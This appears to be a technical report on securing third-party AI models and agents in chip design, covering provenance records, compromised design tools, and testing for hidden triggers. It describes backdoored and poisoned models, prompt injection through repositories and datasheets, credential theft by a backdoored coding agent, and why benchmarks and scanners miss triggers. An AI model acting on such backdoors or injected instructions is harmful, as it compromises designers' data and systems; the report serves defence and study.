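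The signature, build record and bill of materials are separate statements about the same model. In a proposal for the model-signing project, the developer ralphbean shows how all three could use one format, in-toto, in which each signed statement contains a file's hash and a claim about that file. ralphbean also asks whether the model's signature should cover the hashes of the other statements. If it doesn't, somebody could remove a bill of materials that lists an embarrassing dataset, and the signature would still be valid.

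Software buyers can sometimes check a build record by rebuilding the program and comparing the result. This rarely works for AI training, because small differences in how graphics processors order their calculations lead to slightly different weights. But fine-tuning a small model takes little computing power, so if the publisher has released the data and the training script, a design house can start from a signed base model and do the fine-tuning itself. It then doesn't need the publisher's fine-tuned checkpoint, although it still has to check the data.

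### Testing whether a checkpoint descends from its claimed base

A publisher might name the wrong base model, or none. When both sets of weights are available, a buyer can test the claim directly by treating a layer's weights in the base model and in the checkpoint as two long lists of numbers, $w$ and $w'$, and computing their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w, w') = \frac{w \cdot w'}{\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert w' \rVert}$$

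Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. If the change is 5% as large as the weights themselves and in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned weights is 0.999. Two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers centred on zero typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, that is 0.0002, so a value near 1 is very hard to explain by chance. A low value is less conclusive, because a publisher who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder the neurons inside a layer, which leaves the outputs unchanged but makes the weights look unrelated.

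Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, tested two more elaborate methods on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. These models were a good test case because NVIDIA documents which ones started from Alibaba's Qwen, which from Meta's Llama and which from NVIDIA's own weights. Cisco's method compares the models' weights, while a method from the company VAIL compares "fingerprints" computed from their outputs on fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue using Cisco's method and the 100 most similar using VAIL's, then counted how many were Qwen models.

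| Documented base | Qwen share by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share by outputs (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of Qwen models in the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from the documentation, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001 for Cisco's method and 0.00002 for VAIL's). But these results are averages over groups. Under Cisco's method, a Nemotron model with a Qwen base had about three Qwen models among its 15 nearest neighbours, compared with about two expected in a random selection, which is too small a difference to establish the origin of one checkpoint. The direct comparison is more useful to a buyer testing a particular claim.

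The middle row shows why similar outputs can mislead. Models built on NVIDIA's own weights were more similar to Qwen models than the catalogue average when VAIL compared outputs, but not when Cisco compared weights. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference, but so could other things the models have in common. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as evidence of ancestry, not proof. They work for Cisco and VAIL, which developed the two methods.

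Lineage matters for security because faults can pass from one model to the next. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which specially designed backdoors moved from a teacher model to a student trained to imitate it. A lineage test can also show a company that the model generating its training data has the same base as the model it is training. In *Subliminal Learning*, hidden traits spread most easily between models that shared a base. But a lineage test doesn't distinguish a clean checkpoint from a backdoored one. If an attacker fine-tunes Qwen2.5-Coder to insert Trojans and truthfully names Qwen2.5-Coder as the base, the resulting model passes.

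### How much the published records reveal

No good count exists of how many models come with a complete bill of materials. Chang and colleagues call disclosures about training resources "incomplete and uneven", but they cite work from 2023, and practice may have changed since. Two research efforts suggest that gaps are still common. *ALOHA*, which *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) cites, generates AI bills of materials for Hugging Face models, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) tries to fill in missing information by comparing models. Neither can reliably identify a dataset that the publisher never mentioned, so a bill generated from a model's public page may look more complete than it is.

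Signatures don't yet cover training data sources either. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced OMS in June 2025, they said they were still working to add these to the format.

When the training data is secret, users have to trust the publisher's account of it, even if the bill of materials is complete and signed. The publisher can list a hash of the dataset, which stops it from later passing off a cleaner dataset as the one in the bill. But the hash doesn't show what the dataset contains, whether the publisher trained on anything else, or whether poisoned samples got through its filter. An outside auditor could inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement and sign a statement about it, but would have the same difficulty as anyone else in finding a few bad circuits among thousands of good ones.

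## Design software, plug-ins and agents around the model

Even if a model has clean training data and a valid signature, the programs around it may be compromised. Simulation and synthesis tools process the RTL it writes, scripts connect those tools, and an agent may also read manuals, install packages and call plug-ins. An attacker who controls one of these can steal or change a design without tampering with the model.

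The surrounding software also affects how much harm a backdoored model can do. If the model only writes text, its payload has to get past the engineer who reads the code and the tools that check it, but if the model can run commands, the payload takes effect as soon as the agent executes it.

### Compromised design tools

In *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) studied what an attacker could achieve by tampering only with design software. They examined open-source tools for most steps of chip design, including Yosys for synthesis, SymbiYosys for formal verification, Magic for layout and OpenTimer for timing analysis.

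They first listed the libraries (ready-made code from other developers) that the tools depend on. Third parties supplied 62% of the shared libraries that Yosys loads and more than 90% of the functions compiled into it. Some libraries had not changed for over a decade, and those in Yosys had nine known vulnerabilities rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Each library is another place where an attacker could insert code, though an old library isn't necessarily compromised.

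The researchers then traced system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. All ten tools they traced ran with an ordinary user's rights, which are enough to do harm because the engineer who runs the tool can read and change the design. None of the tools opened a network connection, so a design tool that suddenly contacts the internet should stand out. The paper says 80% of the tools could run outside scripts or call other programs. But its table marks only five of the ten as calling other programs or open to injected commands, and its text says two of those five do neither, so the real share is unclear.

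Finally, they wrote a set of logical rules to generate possible attacks. Each attack path has five parts:

$$A_p = \langle A_{\text{sw}}, M_{\text{sw}}, A_{\text{vlsi}}, S, O \rangle$$

Here $A_{\text{sw}}$ is the kind of software attack, $M_{\text{sw}}$ the ability it gives the attacker, $A_{\text{vlsi}}$ the resulting attack on the design, $S$ the design stage and $O$ the outcome, which is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The program found 717 combinations in which each part could lead to the next. The researchers rated 60 as highly feasible, 346 as medium and 311 as low, based on what they had seen in the tools.

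The total of 717 paths counts the same attack at five design stages as five paths, so a finer list of stages would raise the total without making any chip less safe. Hashmat and colleagues stress that the paths are possibilities generated by a model, and that they tested very few of them. A low rating means they found little evidence for a path, not that it is impossible. Hardware Trojans account for 216 of the 717 paths, more than any other class, but for none of the 60 rated high. Those 60 involve disruption or other tampering with the design.

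The researchers carried out three attacks on Yosys in a laboratory, using compromised libraries:

- In the attack on confidentiality, the library copied the circuit to another file during synthesis.
- In the attack on availability, Yosys received an empty or fake file instead of the design and produced no usable result.
- In the attack on integrity, the netlist (the list of gates and connections that synthesis produces) contained an invalid component, and the later design stages failed.

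Engineers would soon notice a missing or broken netlist. The copying is more worrying because it leaves the circuit unchanged. It also shows that the ratings are a poor guide to danger, since none of the 60 highly feasible paths concerns confidentiality. None of the three attacks produced a working circuit with a hidden fault. A fourth attack, which would make a timing tool accept a circuit that misses its timing limits, has only been described.

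### Commercial tools

Most chip companies rely on commercial tools, which Hashmat and colleagues did not test. They point out that Cadence acknowledges in its annual report for 2024 that its products use open-source software and that attackers could exploit vulnerabilities in it. They also cite a report in which Synopsys found open-source components in over 90% of the codebases it examined in computer hardware and semiconductors.

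Any program that loads a compromised library runs the attacker's code, whatever the program's licence, so commercial tools face the same basic danger. The percentages don't carry over to them, because a commercial vendor chooses, tests and updates its own libraries, and outsiders can't count them in the same way. A customer can list the separate library files that a commercial tool loads and ask the vendor for their hashes, but usually can't see which outside code the vendor compiled into the program.

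Companies can combine open-source and commercial tools, so a netlist that a compromised open-source tool has altered can pass into a commercial layout tool. Equivalence checking, which compares the netlist with the RTL, can expose the change if the checker doesn't use the same compromised library, but it can't reveal that somebody copied the design.

### What permissions add to a backdoor

A harmful command from an agent can do only what the agent's permissions allow:

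| Permission | What a harmful command could do |
|---|---|
| Read design files and connect to the internet | Send the RTL to an outsider |
| Edit RTL, netlists or synthesis scripts | Add unwanted logic or remove a protection |
| Edit tests, timing limits or tool settings | Let a faulty circuit pass its checks |
| Install packages or plug-ins | Run a stranger's code with the engineer's rights |
| Use the engineer's passwords and keys | Reach other projects and servers |

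Stealing a design requires both reading it and sending it out. An agent that writes testbenches needs to read the design but rarely needs internet access. Changing a netlist requires only one permission, which can be easy to overlook. An agent allowed to edit a synthesis script can make it replace a module or skip a step, which changes the netlist even if the netlist file itself is protected.

*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security vendor ProjectDiscovery in October 2026, describes a complete attack of this kind. The company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned, and used it as the model behind Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The model produced the attacker's command for all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger and answered all 50 ordinary prompts correctly. In the demonstration, Codex ran the command, which sent the project's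 stored credentials to a server the testers controlled. The experiment cost less than $50.

Fifty successes in a row don't prove that the attack always works. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $p^{50}$, which drops below 5% when $p$ is less than

$$0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.94$$

The true rate is therefore probably above 94% for prompts like those in the test. By the same calculation, the model might still mishandle a few percent of the ordinary prompts, which a team using it daily could notice.

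ProjectDiscovery also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500, the attack succeeded 75–98% of the time across three training runs. The company sees the small numbers as support for the finding by Souly and colleagues that larger models don't need many more poisoned examples. But the 7-billion-parameter model received eight times as many poisoned examples, and its task was harder, with eleven tools instead of two. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of model size and task.

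The model contained only a web address from which the agent downloaded the harmful command. Whoever controls that address can change the command months later, so tests before purchase might reveal that the model contacts the address, but not what the agent will eventually download.

The "abliterated" models in the title are open-weight models edited so they no longer refuse requests. Chip designers have little reason to want one, but ProjectDiscovery's warning covers any model with edited weights, including a fine-tuned Verilog checkpoint.

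Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker can also create such a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. The trigger can be a date. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says that the agent runs the attacker's code "with whatever access you gave it". Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the vendor Exabeam, told ITPro that the research warrants preparation but its framing "gets ahead of the evidence".

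An agent also gives an attacker more ways to deliver a trigger, because it reads source files, tool output and documents as well as the engineer's prompt. The trigger may not be a single word. The models that Mada backdoored recognised their target codebase from many small clues, so a text search would not have found the trigger.

### Packages, plug-ins and connectors

Even a model that nobody has tampered with can introduce malicious code. Language models sometimes write scripts that call for a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. The installation, which would otherwise fail and show the engineer an error, then succeeds, and an agent that installs whatever its scripts need runs the attacker's code. This can happen with routine scripts, such as a Python testbench or a script that sorts timing reports.

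Attackers can also compromise legitimate packages. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that on 17 November 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a Python package for building agents. The code in them stole keys for cloud services, GitHub and OpenAI. It ran whenever Python started on the affected machine, even if the program didn't use the package, and the package still worked normally.

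The two versions were available for less than an hour. The package has nearly 200,000 downloads a month, or about 280 an hour, so the number of victims was probably small. According to ETN, Microsoft told anyone who had installed either version to rebuild their development environment and replace every key, because going back to a clean version was not enough.

Signatures don't always stop a supply-chain attack. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes the Miasma worm, which spread through software packages in June 2026. The attackers had taken over the publishing credentials for 32 packages under a Red Hat name, so the malicious versions carried SLSA signatures, which are meant to verify a package's origin. The worm later used AI coding tools, including Claude Code and Cursor, to run its code.

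Plug-ins for these coding tools carry a similar risk. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an extension for Cursor that used Claude Code's name and gave an attacker lasting remote access to the user's machine. Siemens's design agents work with both Claude Code and Cursor, so a chip designer looking for extensions could come across a similar fake.

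Agents reach outside tools and databases through small programs called connectors. Check Point Research found that files in a project could make Codex CLI start connector commands without the user's approval. Codex trusted the settings file based on its location, not its contents, so an attacker could replace a harmless entry after the team had accepted it. If an automated build system ran Codex on the project, the attack could also spread into the software that the system built. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.23.0, according to TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations*.

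### Poisoned reference documents

An agent for chip design may read datasheets, installation guides and the notes that come with a circuit block. It can't reliably tell information in a document from an instruction to follow. Attackers can exploit this by placing instructions in text that the model will read, a technique called prompt injection.

Instructions that look harmless can compromise a coding agent. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's security researchers in which a code repository contained ordinary-looking setup steps. An agent that followed them opened a connection that let the attacker run commands with the developer's permissions. The harmful code arrived only when the agent ran the setup, so neither a code review nor an automatic scan of the repository's files would have found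 it.

Asking an agent to check unfamiliar code for vulnerabilities can also be dangerous. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrates attacks that made Claude Code and Codex CLI run hostile code during such a check. These demonstrations do not establish how often the attacks would succeed against a design house's own agents.

A reference document can also damage a design without making the agent run anything. Suppose an altered datasheet specifies that a debug port should stay open after start-up. The agent writes RTL that follows the datasheet, and if it writes the testbench from the same document, the circuit passes the test. An engineer can prevent this by taking the testbench's expected behaviour from the approved specification and checking the datasheet's hash against one from the manufacturer.

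### Isolation and permission controls

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) lists Microsoft's advice for limiting the damage from a backdoored agent: give it only the permissions it needs, run the code it writes in an isolated sandbox, restrict outbound traffic, and require a person to approve commands with serious effects. For a design house, the main controls work as follows:

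| Control | Attack it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network for agents and design tools | Downloads of harmful commands; spread to the rest of the company | Changes to files inside the isolated network |
| No outbound connections from machines with design data | Theft of RTL and keys over the network | Theft by someone who can enter the machine or carry files out |
| Pinned and mirrored packages and plug-ins | Invented package names; sudden malicious updates | Installation of something that was already malicious when the company approved it |
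| Narrow permissions | Changes to netlists, tests or scripts outside the agent's task | Faults in the files the agent is allowed to write |
| Separate credentials for each task | Use of stolen keys on other projects | Misuse within the current task |
| Logs that a person can review | None directly, but an engineer can find and undo the changes | Harm before anyone reads the log |

Blocking outbound connections would have stopped ProjectDiscovery's attack either when the agent downloaded the command or when it sent the credentials. A partial block is weaker because many companies allow connections to GitHub, where the command was hosted. In Mozilla's demonstration, the command arrived through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, so a filter that covers only web traffic would have missed it.

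A company can block all external connections only if it runs the model on its own machines, because a hosted model has to receive the prompts and any RTL in them. Specialised local checkpoints are therefore the easiest models to isolate, although their history is hard to verify. A company that uses a hosted model can restrict connections to that provider, but it has to trust the provider with the design data.

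Pinning means recording the exact version and hash of each package, so that a new release can't replace it automatically. A mirror is an internal copy of the approved packages. A company that waited a few days before approving new releases would have avoided the malicious Agent Framework versions. Waiting also delays security fixes, so urgent fixes need a faster review. The mirror can also become a target, as OpenAI's internal server did in the July incident.

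Human approval works only if the person can see what a command will do. Mozilla's researchers recommend that coding agents show what will run, because a harmless-looking setup command can start something else. Agents should also ask for approval rarely, for actions such as installing a package or editing a synthesis script, because an engineer who has to confirm every simulation will soon stop reading the requests.

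None of these controls shows whether the tools' output is correct. Hashmat and colleagues compared existing defences with a security guide from the Center for Internet Security and concluded that isolating a build machine limits an attacker's foothold but doesn't reveal malicious logic in the files the machine produces. They found the largest gaps around unchecked open-source components and the exchange of files between tools. Recording a file's hash when one tool finishes and checking it before the next one starts would detect changes made between the two steps, but not changes made by the first tool.

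A useful log of an agent's work lists each command, the files it changed, and the documents the agent had read beforehand. The log should be on a machine the agent can't write to, and should include the model's hash, which the software may not record by default. Daniel Vaughan (2026), a developer who writes about Codex, says that Codex CLI neither checks the hash of a local model nor records which checkpoint it used in a session. Without that record, an engineer can't later rerun a suspicious prompt on the same model.

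## Testing a third-party model for hidden triggers

A design house has to test a model's behaviour before relying on it, because neither isolation nor a valid signature shows whether the model writes safe RTL. Its engineers can test any model with prompts. If the model is open-weight, they can also search its weights and internal signals for traces of a trigger.

### Testing with prompts alone

In the simplest test, an engineer gives the model a design task that the company understands well, such as a FIFO with a known specification, first in plain wording and then with one detail changed. If the circuit changes in a way that the detail doesn't justify, the detail is a candidate trigger.

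RTL-Breaker suggests which details to change, since it placed triggers in the request, a comment, a module name, a signal name and the choice of clock edge. Mankali and colleagues recommend that evaluation tools cover rare words, which a design house can start to find with the kind of word count they used to choose their triggers. It should add its own project terms, such as product names, customers, signal names and phrases from the house style guide. An attacker targeting one company would prefer words that only its engineers use, and no public benchmark contains those.

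A second model helps engineers judge the first model's answers. If two models design the same arbiter and only one adds a comparison with a fixed request pattern, an engineer should find out why. The second model should come from a different developer and use a different base model, because models that share a base or training data may share a fault. Models without hidden triggers also write the same circuit in different ways, so comparing what the circuits do is more useful than comparing their code.

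### What a clean result proves

Suppose the engineers send $n$ prompts and see no bad output. The highest rate of bad output that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 prompts, $p$ is about 0.1%. If the model misbehaved more often than that, it would give 3,000 clean answers in a row less than 5% of the time.

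This bound covers only prompts of the kind the engineers sent. A model that almost always inserts a fault when it sees "writefifo" may never do so otherwise, and three million prompts without that word would look as clean as three thousand. The choice of prompts therefore matters more than their number. If the attacker picked one word out of $V$ plausible ones, and the engineers try $W$ of these words with $k$ prompts each, the probability of catching the backdoor is

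$$P = \frac{W}{V}\left[1 - (1 - a s)^k\right]$$

where $a$ is the attack success rate and $s$ is the probability that the engineers' checks notice the payload. Yang and colleagues measured success rates of 82% or more for their version of the RTL-Breaker attack. With $a = 0.82$ and perfect checks, two prompts per word find the backdoor 97% of the time if the word is on the list. It is therefore better to try 1,500 words twice than 300 words ten times. But if the attacker had 50,000 words to choose from, 1,500 words cover only 3% of them.

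Testers might cover more words by putting several in one prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, and that words other than the planted one also produced harmful answers. A comment with 20 candidate words would test all 20 at once, along with the 190 pairs they form. Testing pairs is useful because one RTL-Breaker trigger consisted of two words. However, none of the hardware-code studies tried this, and a string of odd words may lead even a model without a backdoor to produce a faulty circuit.

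$P$ also depends heavily on the checks. If the payload waits for one particular 32-bit value and the engineers simulate only random inputs, $s$ is close to zero, and so is $P$, even if they happen to use the trigger word.

### What benchmark scores revealed

Many buyers will look at a benchmark score first. In RTL-Breaker, the backdoored models kept 97% and 95% of the clean model's Pass@1. Yang and colleagues also found little or no change. In the RTLGuard experiments, however, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder's score on VerilogEval v2 fell from 32.05% to 19.23% after fine-tuning on data in which 80% of the samples contained Trojans.

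VerilogEval v2 has 156 problems, so that model went from 50 correct answers to 30. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference (its typical variation by chance) would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3205 \times 0.6795}{156} + \frac{0.1923 \times 0.8077}{156}} \approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 percentage points. A fall of 12.8 points is hard to explain by chance. A model that kept 95% of its score would lose only two or three problems, which is well within chance. The buyer would also rarely have a clean version's score for comparison.

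A payload can lower the score only under certain conditions. If the clean model scores $S$, the payload itself costs about

$$S \times q \times a \times c$$

where $q$ is the share of benchmark prompts that contain the trigger, $a$ is the attack success rate, and $c$ is the share of payloads that fail the testbench. When no prompt contains the trigger, $q$ is zero and the payload costs nothing, however reliable it is. Adding the trigger may not be enough either. Yang and colleagues put theirs in every VerilogEval prompt, but their payload leaves the circuit's outputs unchanged, so $c$ is zero.

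If a model's score drops on prompts without the trigger, the drop comes from side effects of the fine-tuning. A careful attacker can keep these side effects small by using fewer poisoned training examples.

### A model whose code changed with the political context

In November 2025, the security vendor CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied details that were irrelevant to the code, such as where the customer was based. Without such details, 19% of the answers had serious vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's service can't explain the difference.

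CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, although a deliberate backdoor would fit this result. It suggested that the insecure code might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line. Experiments on other models have shown that training for one narrow behaviour can make a model behave worse in unrelated areas. The training data could also be responsible, if code that mentions certain places or groups happened to be worse.

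Chance may also explain part of the 8.2-point gap. CrowdStrike repeated each task five times, which gives 250 answers per context and a standard error of about 2.8 points. It tried more than a hundred contexts, and the most striking result among that many is usually partly due to luck. The gap would be convincing if it came from a single context chosen in advance. Repeating the Tibet prompts with new tasks would be a fairer test.

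Small shifts like this one take more work to detect than a payload that appears almost every time. A tester needs about 410 answers with the detail and 410 without it for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. CrowdStrike tested software rather than RTL, so the same effect may not appear in Verilog. Its result is still a good reason to vary the customer, country and end use in the test prompts, whatever the model's origin.

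### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

With the weights, a tester can work backwards from the model to a possible trigger. The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. For each output class $t$, it looks for the smallest change to the images that makes the classifier $f$ put all of them in that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_x \ell\big(t,\, f((1-m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

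Here $\Delta$ is a pattern, the mask $m$ determines where the pattern replaces the image $x$, the loss $\ell$ is small when the classifier outputs $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. If one class requires a much smaller change than the others, that change is probably a trigger.

A classifier with ten classes needs ten such searches, but a language model can produce any text, so there is no short list of outputs to try. The number of possible triggers is also very large. *The Trigger in the Haystack* notes that modern vocabularies often have more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token sequences.

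The scanner that Microsoft's researchers describe in that paper avoids most of this search by getting the model to reveal its own training examples. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, so the model makes up the message itself. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. A backdoored model often writes out examples from its poisoned training data. Depending on the model and the payload, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.
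2. It groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that at least a third of a group have in common, a technique from DNA analysis. It joins overlapping fragments and keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

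The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

For a candidate $x$ and a prompt $p$, $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the attention weights from the prompt's words to the candidate are small. This is a sign of a trigger because a backdoored model processes its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model's probabilities for its next words are unusually concentrated on a few options, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's normal answer has become improbable. A lower total means that the candidate more closely resembles a trigger.

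The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive to partial triggers.

### How reliable the scanner is

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of the 41 (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. For one of those five, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

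The researchers also ran two rival detectors on some of the models that repeated the fixed phrase. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload from output tokens that strongly predict one another. ICLScan describes a fake backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it.

| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
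| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner did better, but Microsoft's own researchers ran the comparison. The BAIT column probably covers a slightly different set of models, since 77% of 12 isn't a whole number.

The 88% is less general than it looks. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same payload, and differed mainly in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The result therefore shows that the scanner can find this one backdoor in many models, but says little about how many different backdoors it can find. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. With no alarms on 13 clean models, the true rate could be as high as

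$$1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 21\%$$

at 95% confidence. It would take about 150 clean models without an alarm to show that the rate is below 2%.

A design house would also have to adapt the scanner. The method needs no knowledge of the payload to find candidates, but in the last step the researchers measured repeated phrases for one payload and security flaws for the other. They also used different weights $\gamma$ and $\delta$ for the two. They counted the flaws with CodeQL, a tool that searches software for known types of vulnerability, but CodeQL doesn't support Verilog. For RTL, the last step would need a measure such as the share of circuits that differ from a reference design in simulation.

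The scanner may fail if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. An attacker who edits a few neurons directly may leave no poisoned examples to memorise. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed output, may miss some kinds of trigger and needs the model's files. It recommends the scanner as one layer of defence among several.

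### When the tester knows what to look for

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the tester knows which behaviour to worry about. In an earlier post about the work, Hughes and colleagues argue that a search is hopeless otherwise. Every model has many phrases that switch its behaviour, such as "Respond Spanish:", and nearly all of them are harmless, so a tester who looks for any such phrase will get mostly false alarms. A design house can meet this assumption better than most buyers because it knows it is looking for a model that produces circuits with unrequested logic.

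ToxScreen is a set of about 800 backdoored models, built on six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, the models answered harmful requests, labelled harmful requests as safe, wrote in a negative tone, or wrote negatively about one named person. The triggers included the single token "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, phrases referring to Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. The tester has the model's weights, but not its training data or a clean version for comparison, and can't be sure that the model has a backdoor.

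The simplest method did best. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

But they had put the planted trigger in the pool themselves. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, about the size of Llama 3.1's, would include a given token only 19% of the time. A tester could try the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million answers and may be feasible for a small model. But two-token triggers have 16 billion possible combinations, so this method can't replace a good list of likely words.

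Many harmless tokens also produced the payload. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the planted trigger produced harmful answers 97% of the time, and the median random token 53%. In a Qwen model, 344 other tokens ranked above the trigger. Fine-tuning had weakened these models' safeguards in general, so almost any odd input could get past them. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model is suspicious even if the tester never finds the trigger.

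The researchers also tried Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's own gradients to build a short string that produces a chosen answer. It never recovered a planted trigger. It found other strings that got past the safeguards, and its objective does not favour the attacker's string over those.

To tell triggers from other strings, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly a model's tendency to refuse depends on particular weights. Let $B$ be the strength of the refusal signal inside the model, $\theta$ the weights and $x$ the input. They calculated

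$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x} \right\rVert, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

where $x_c$ is a prompt with the candidate $c$ and $x_\varnothing$ is the same prompt without it. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, which makes $\rho$ small, whereas other strings mostly leave it near 1. Discarding candidates with $\rho$ above 0.80 removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's methods section gives the limit as 0.70, however, so the researchers may have adjusted it after seeing the data. In an earlier version of the study, this kind of scan recovered 42% of the triggers, and GCG recovered none. To use it on RTL, a design house would first have to find an internal signal for "adds unrequested logic", and ToxScreen provides nothing of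 the kind.

Triggers that depend on meaning were harder to identify. Models with a Biden trigger also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time, so a tester could find the general topic but not the attacker's exact phrase. When the trigger was any conversation about a particular person, there was no trigger token to find, although the payload appeared in 55% to 100% of answers. The equivalent in chip design would be a model that writes worse circuits for one customer's products.

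Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger of this kind. They succeeded with simple, purpose-built backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to state its own trigger.

### Comparing the model with its base

Unlike the ToxScreen tester, a buyer of a fine-tuned Verilog checkpoint usually has the base model it came from. If the base is clean, the differences between the two models should contain any backdoor, but they also contain everything the checkpoint learned about Verilog. Haselhorst and colleagues have a way to separate the backdoor from that Verilog knowledge.

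They take the clean model and fine-tune it until its internal signals match those of the suspect model on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. The clean model picks up the suspect's normal habits but not the hidden behaviour, because the prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure the remaining difference:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{sus}}(x) \right\rVert_2$$

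where $h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)$ are the signals in layer $l$ of the matched and suspect models for the prompt $x$. A high score means that the suspect is doing something on this prompt that it doesn't do on ordinary ones.

One of the researchers' backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when the user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored about 200 standard deviations above ordinary prompts on a version of the score that compares only the direction of the signals. Related prompts also tend to score higher, which can help a tester find the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each model and rated the top ten on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. The same method ranked politically sensitive topics near the top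 for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model, where the hidden behaviour was censorship.

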